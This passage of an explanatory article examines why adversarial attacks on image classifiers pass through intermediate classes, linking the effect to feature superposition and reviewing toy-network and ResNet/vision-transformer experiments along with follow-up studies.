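| 57% | −0.08 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 3 |
| 64% | −0.22 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 3 and 4 tie |
| 100% | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 4 |

Class 2 leads from about 36 to 50 per cent of the way and class 3 from 50 to 64 per cent. On the shorter path from class 1 to class 3, class 2 leads from 31 to 69 per cent. A path between neighbouring classes has no intermediate class. If a real network were arranged like this, distant targets would have more intermediate classes than close ones, and an attack in the opposite direction would pass through the same classes in reverse order. Both predictions are easy to test, and neither follows from an arrangement with equal angles between classes.

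How crowded must the classes be? If all class vectors have length 1 and the weights match the means, source and target tie halfway. A third class j leads somewhere on the line only if it is ahead at that point, which requires

cos(j, s) + cos(j, t) > 1 + cos(s, t)

If the source and target are at right angles, the third class needs an average cosine of more than 0.5 with the two of them. Random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so such a class would almost never arise by chance. Mopuri and colleagues found cosines well below 0.5 between the weights of most GoogLeNet classes, including lookalikes such as brain coral and jackfruit. The condition is only a rough guide here, because GoogLeNet's weights differ in length and may not match its class means. Still, such low cosines make it unlikely that "ostrich" lies on the straight line between the means of "panda"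 and "vulture".

When classes are crowded around a circle, their order affects the network's accuracy. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a two-dimensional last layer on CIFAR-10 pictures of cars, trucks, cats and dogs. The four classes settled at right angles around a circle, with cat and dog next to each other in all five runs. When the researchers forced cat and dog to opposite sides, test accuracy was 89.95 per cent, against 91.90 and 92.13 per cent for the two other orders. Training therefore tends to place similar classes together, so a class that lies between two others should often have something in common with one of them.

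### How unrelated features can raise a class

So far each class has had one direction. A network also has to represent fur, feathers, beaks, grass and much else, probably far more features than it has dimensions. In superposition, it stores them along directions that overlap. If feature i has direction v_i and strength a_i, the representation is the sum of all a_i·v_i. Reading out feature j then gives

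v_j·h = a_j + the sum of a_i(v_i·v_j) over all other features i

assuming that v_j has length 1. The second part is interference, a contribution from features that have nothing to do with j except that their directions overlap with its direction.

In ordinary images, few features are active at once, so interference stays small. Suppose 100 features each overlap with the ostrich direction by 0.1, some positively and some negatively. An image that activates five of them at a strength of 1 each changes the ostrich signal by at most 0.5, and usually by much less because the contributions partly cancel. A network can ignore disturbances of this size by requiring a minimum signal. But an attacker can change all 100 features by only 0.1 each and choose every sign so that the contributions add up. The total is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, the same as fully activating the ostrich feature itself.

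Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose superposition as a major cause of adversarial examples, and perhaps the main one. They add that the effect can build up because each layer passes its false signals on to the next. An attack that pushes a panda image towards "vulture" would also raise the score of any other class whose direction overlaps with the features the attack changes, even if that class looks like neither a panda nor a vulture.

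### A toy network with known features

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on an artificial task in which they knew every feature. The input has several numbers for each class, which count as evidence for that class, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. The network compresses the input into a few dimensions and then computes the logits. After an attack, they could add up the evidence again and check whether the correct answer had changed.

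If W_e is the table of weights that squeezes the input, the best perturbation of a given Euclidean norm for closing the gap between source and target is

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

Each input number thus changes according to how much better its direction matches the target than it matches the source. The average cosine between the perturbations this formula gives and those that projected gradient descent found was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. For random perturbations it was 0.

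One of the paper's illustrations uses seven classes in two dimensions, like the circle above. On an ideal circle with one input number per class, the formula moves the representation exactly along the straight line from class 1 to class 4. The table shows the state 43 per cent of the way along that line, if the evidence for class 1 starts at 1 and all other evidence starts at 0. The calculation does not apply the task's rule that inputs lie between 0 and 1.

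| Class | Evidence in the input | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (source) | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 4 (target) | 0.23 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 0.19 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 0.00 | −0.22 |
| 7 | −0.19 | −0.03 |

The correct answer is still class 1 by a wide margin, but the network predicts class 2, even though the attack has removed evidence for class 2. Most of class 2's logit comes from the remaining evidence for class 1, because the two classes' directions overlap by 0.62. All the changes to the input lower class 1's logit. A class that is neither the source nor the target can therefore lead without gaining any evidence of its own, because interference lowers its logit less than the source's.

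Stevinson and colleagues note in an appendix that following the formula may lead the network to predict an intermediate class before the target, and that iterated attacks deal with this by recomputing the gradient. They did not count how often these intermediate predictions occurred.

The close match between attacks and formula is weaker evidence for superposition than it may seem, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of z_t − z_s and holds whether or not the features overlap. The control experiments show that overlap did cause the vulnerability in this task. When the network had enough dimensions to put all classes at right angles, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at any strength tested. When the researchers kept one class at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes left its inputs unchanged. With two dimensions and the strongest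 attack in one set of tests, accuracy fell from 100 per cent for two classes to 24.9 per cent for eight. The class at right angles also suggests that a third class that overlaps with neither source nor target should have a flat logit.

### Do different networks share an arrangement?

Whether two networks have the same intermediate classes depends on how similarly they arrange their classes. In the toy task, Stevinson and colleagues could control this similarity through the data. With 6 classes in 2 dimensions, networks trained from different random starting points had an average similarity of only 0.18 when the inputs were unrelated. The similarity was 0.92 when some classes' inputs tended to be active together in a fixed overall pattern.

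Attacks transferred far more often between networks when their arrangements of classes converged. The October 2025 version of the paper gives transfer rates of 18 and 94 per cent, and the 2026 version reports a rise from 5 to 98 per cent. If third classes depend on the same overlaps, attacks on different networks trained on strongly patterned data should also pass through the same third classes.

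For a more realistic test, the researchers trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 from each of five random starting points, then froze each network and replaced its final step with a bottleneck, a narrow layer that forces the ten classes into 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions. The table shows the results for attacks under the maximum norm, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. "Accuracy kept" is the share of the clean accuracy that remained under attack.

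| Dimensions | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy kept at ε = 0.01 (%) | Transfer at ε = 0.05 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54 | 61.7 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 67 | 69.6 | 32.1 |
| 5 | 76 | 77.0 | 25.9 |
| 10 | 81 | 81.8 | 25.4 |

The classes settled in a similar order in all five networks, often with related classes such as cat and dog together. An attack from one side of this arrangement to the other might therefore pass through the same animal classes on every network. The network with the narrowest bottleneck was less robust, possibly because its classes were crowded together. But it also lost a third of its clean accuracy. Images that it barely classifies correctly lie close to a boundary and are easy to push across, which could also explain the lower robustness.

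The order also depended on how well the network could tell the classes apart. When the researchers started from a stronger transformer, pretrained on millions of other images and almost perfect at classifying CIFAR-10, the classes were about equally far apart and their order varied at random from run to run. They suggest that a weaker network places the classes it confuses near each other, and that a nearly perfect one makes too few such errors to guide the order. In a two-dimensional bottleneck, a path across the circle would still pass through other classes, but these would be arbitrary, reflecting only where that network happened to place them.

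The 2026 version extends the tests to CIFAR-100 and two other datasets, and includes networks without an added bottleneck. In those networks, a standard penalty on large weights reduces how many dimensions they effectively use. This makes the account more plausible for ordinary networks, though most of the detailed evidence still comes from layers the researchers deliberately narrowed.

Vulnerability can also arise without overlap. Stevinson and colleagues trained a network to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It learned to do this with sine and cosine waves, which it stored at right angles to one another. Small perturbations still fooled it by distorting the waves. The researchers constructed one such perturbation by hand, with a norm of 0.22, compared with 0.17 for those found by projected gradient descent. None of these attacks transferred to networks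 that had learned different frequencies.

### Evidence from a full-sized network

Gorton and Lewis used a different toy network, which compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then approximately reconstructs them. The rarer each feature is in the data, the more features the network stores. They trained 30 such networks and attacked each with perturbations a tenth as large as the average input. Networks that stored more features per dimension were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, in which each feature interferes with only one other. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. One ordinary network they examined closely had about twice the average interference of its adversarially trained counterpart.

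For ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis couldn't count the features directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which learn a long list of features and rebuild a layer's activity from a few of them at a time. Rebuilding should be harder if the layer packs in more features. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition.

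They also counted how many of these learned features were active in 100,000 clean images and in attacked versions of them. In the last of the four main stages, the average rose from 126 to 351 under projected gradient descent. This fits the idea that an attack works by switching on many features a little. Some of the extra features might well support a third class.

The single-step attack complicates that reading. Under the fast gradient sign method, the average in the same stage rose only from 126 to 128. Yet in the tests by Filus and Cruz-Duarte, the single-step attack usually ended in a third class, while projected gradient descent hardly ever did. The comparison is loose because the networks differed and the attacks had different aims, but it doesn't support the idea that third classes appear because an attack activates many more features.

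Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not vary the amount of superposition in ResNet-18 and measure the effect on its robustness. Their measurements therefore show that adversarial training changes the autoencoders' results, which they attribute to superposition.

### Replies and follow-up work

Later studies disagree about whether robustness and superposition go together. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a layer effectively stores per neuron. It finds that adversarial training doesn't always lower this number, and that its effect depends on how complex the task is relative to the network's capacity. The paper concludes that these results contradict the simple version of the hypothesis.

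*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that when the number does fall, it is because adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features. With fewer features to store, the network can keep them further apart. The dropped features had more interference on average than those the network kept, which tended to form opposite pairs. If this is right, non-robust features and superposition are parts of the same explanation, and adversarial training should remove many of the overlaps that could raise a third class's score.

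The autoencoders are another weak point. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score therefore doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly says that, in language models, methods of this kind can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. It still treats superposition in large models as a hypothesis.

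Neither Stevinson and colleagues nor Gorton and Lewis recorded which classes their attacks passed through, although both could have. To test the predictions directly, an experimenter would first use a network's class means and weights to predict which third classes an attack would pass through for many pairs of source and target. They would then run the attacks and save the representation and label at every step. The predictions would be useful only if they beat a simple guess based on the classes with the highest logits on the clean image. The saved representations would also show whether a third class appeared because it lay between the other two or because the path bent towards it.
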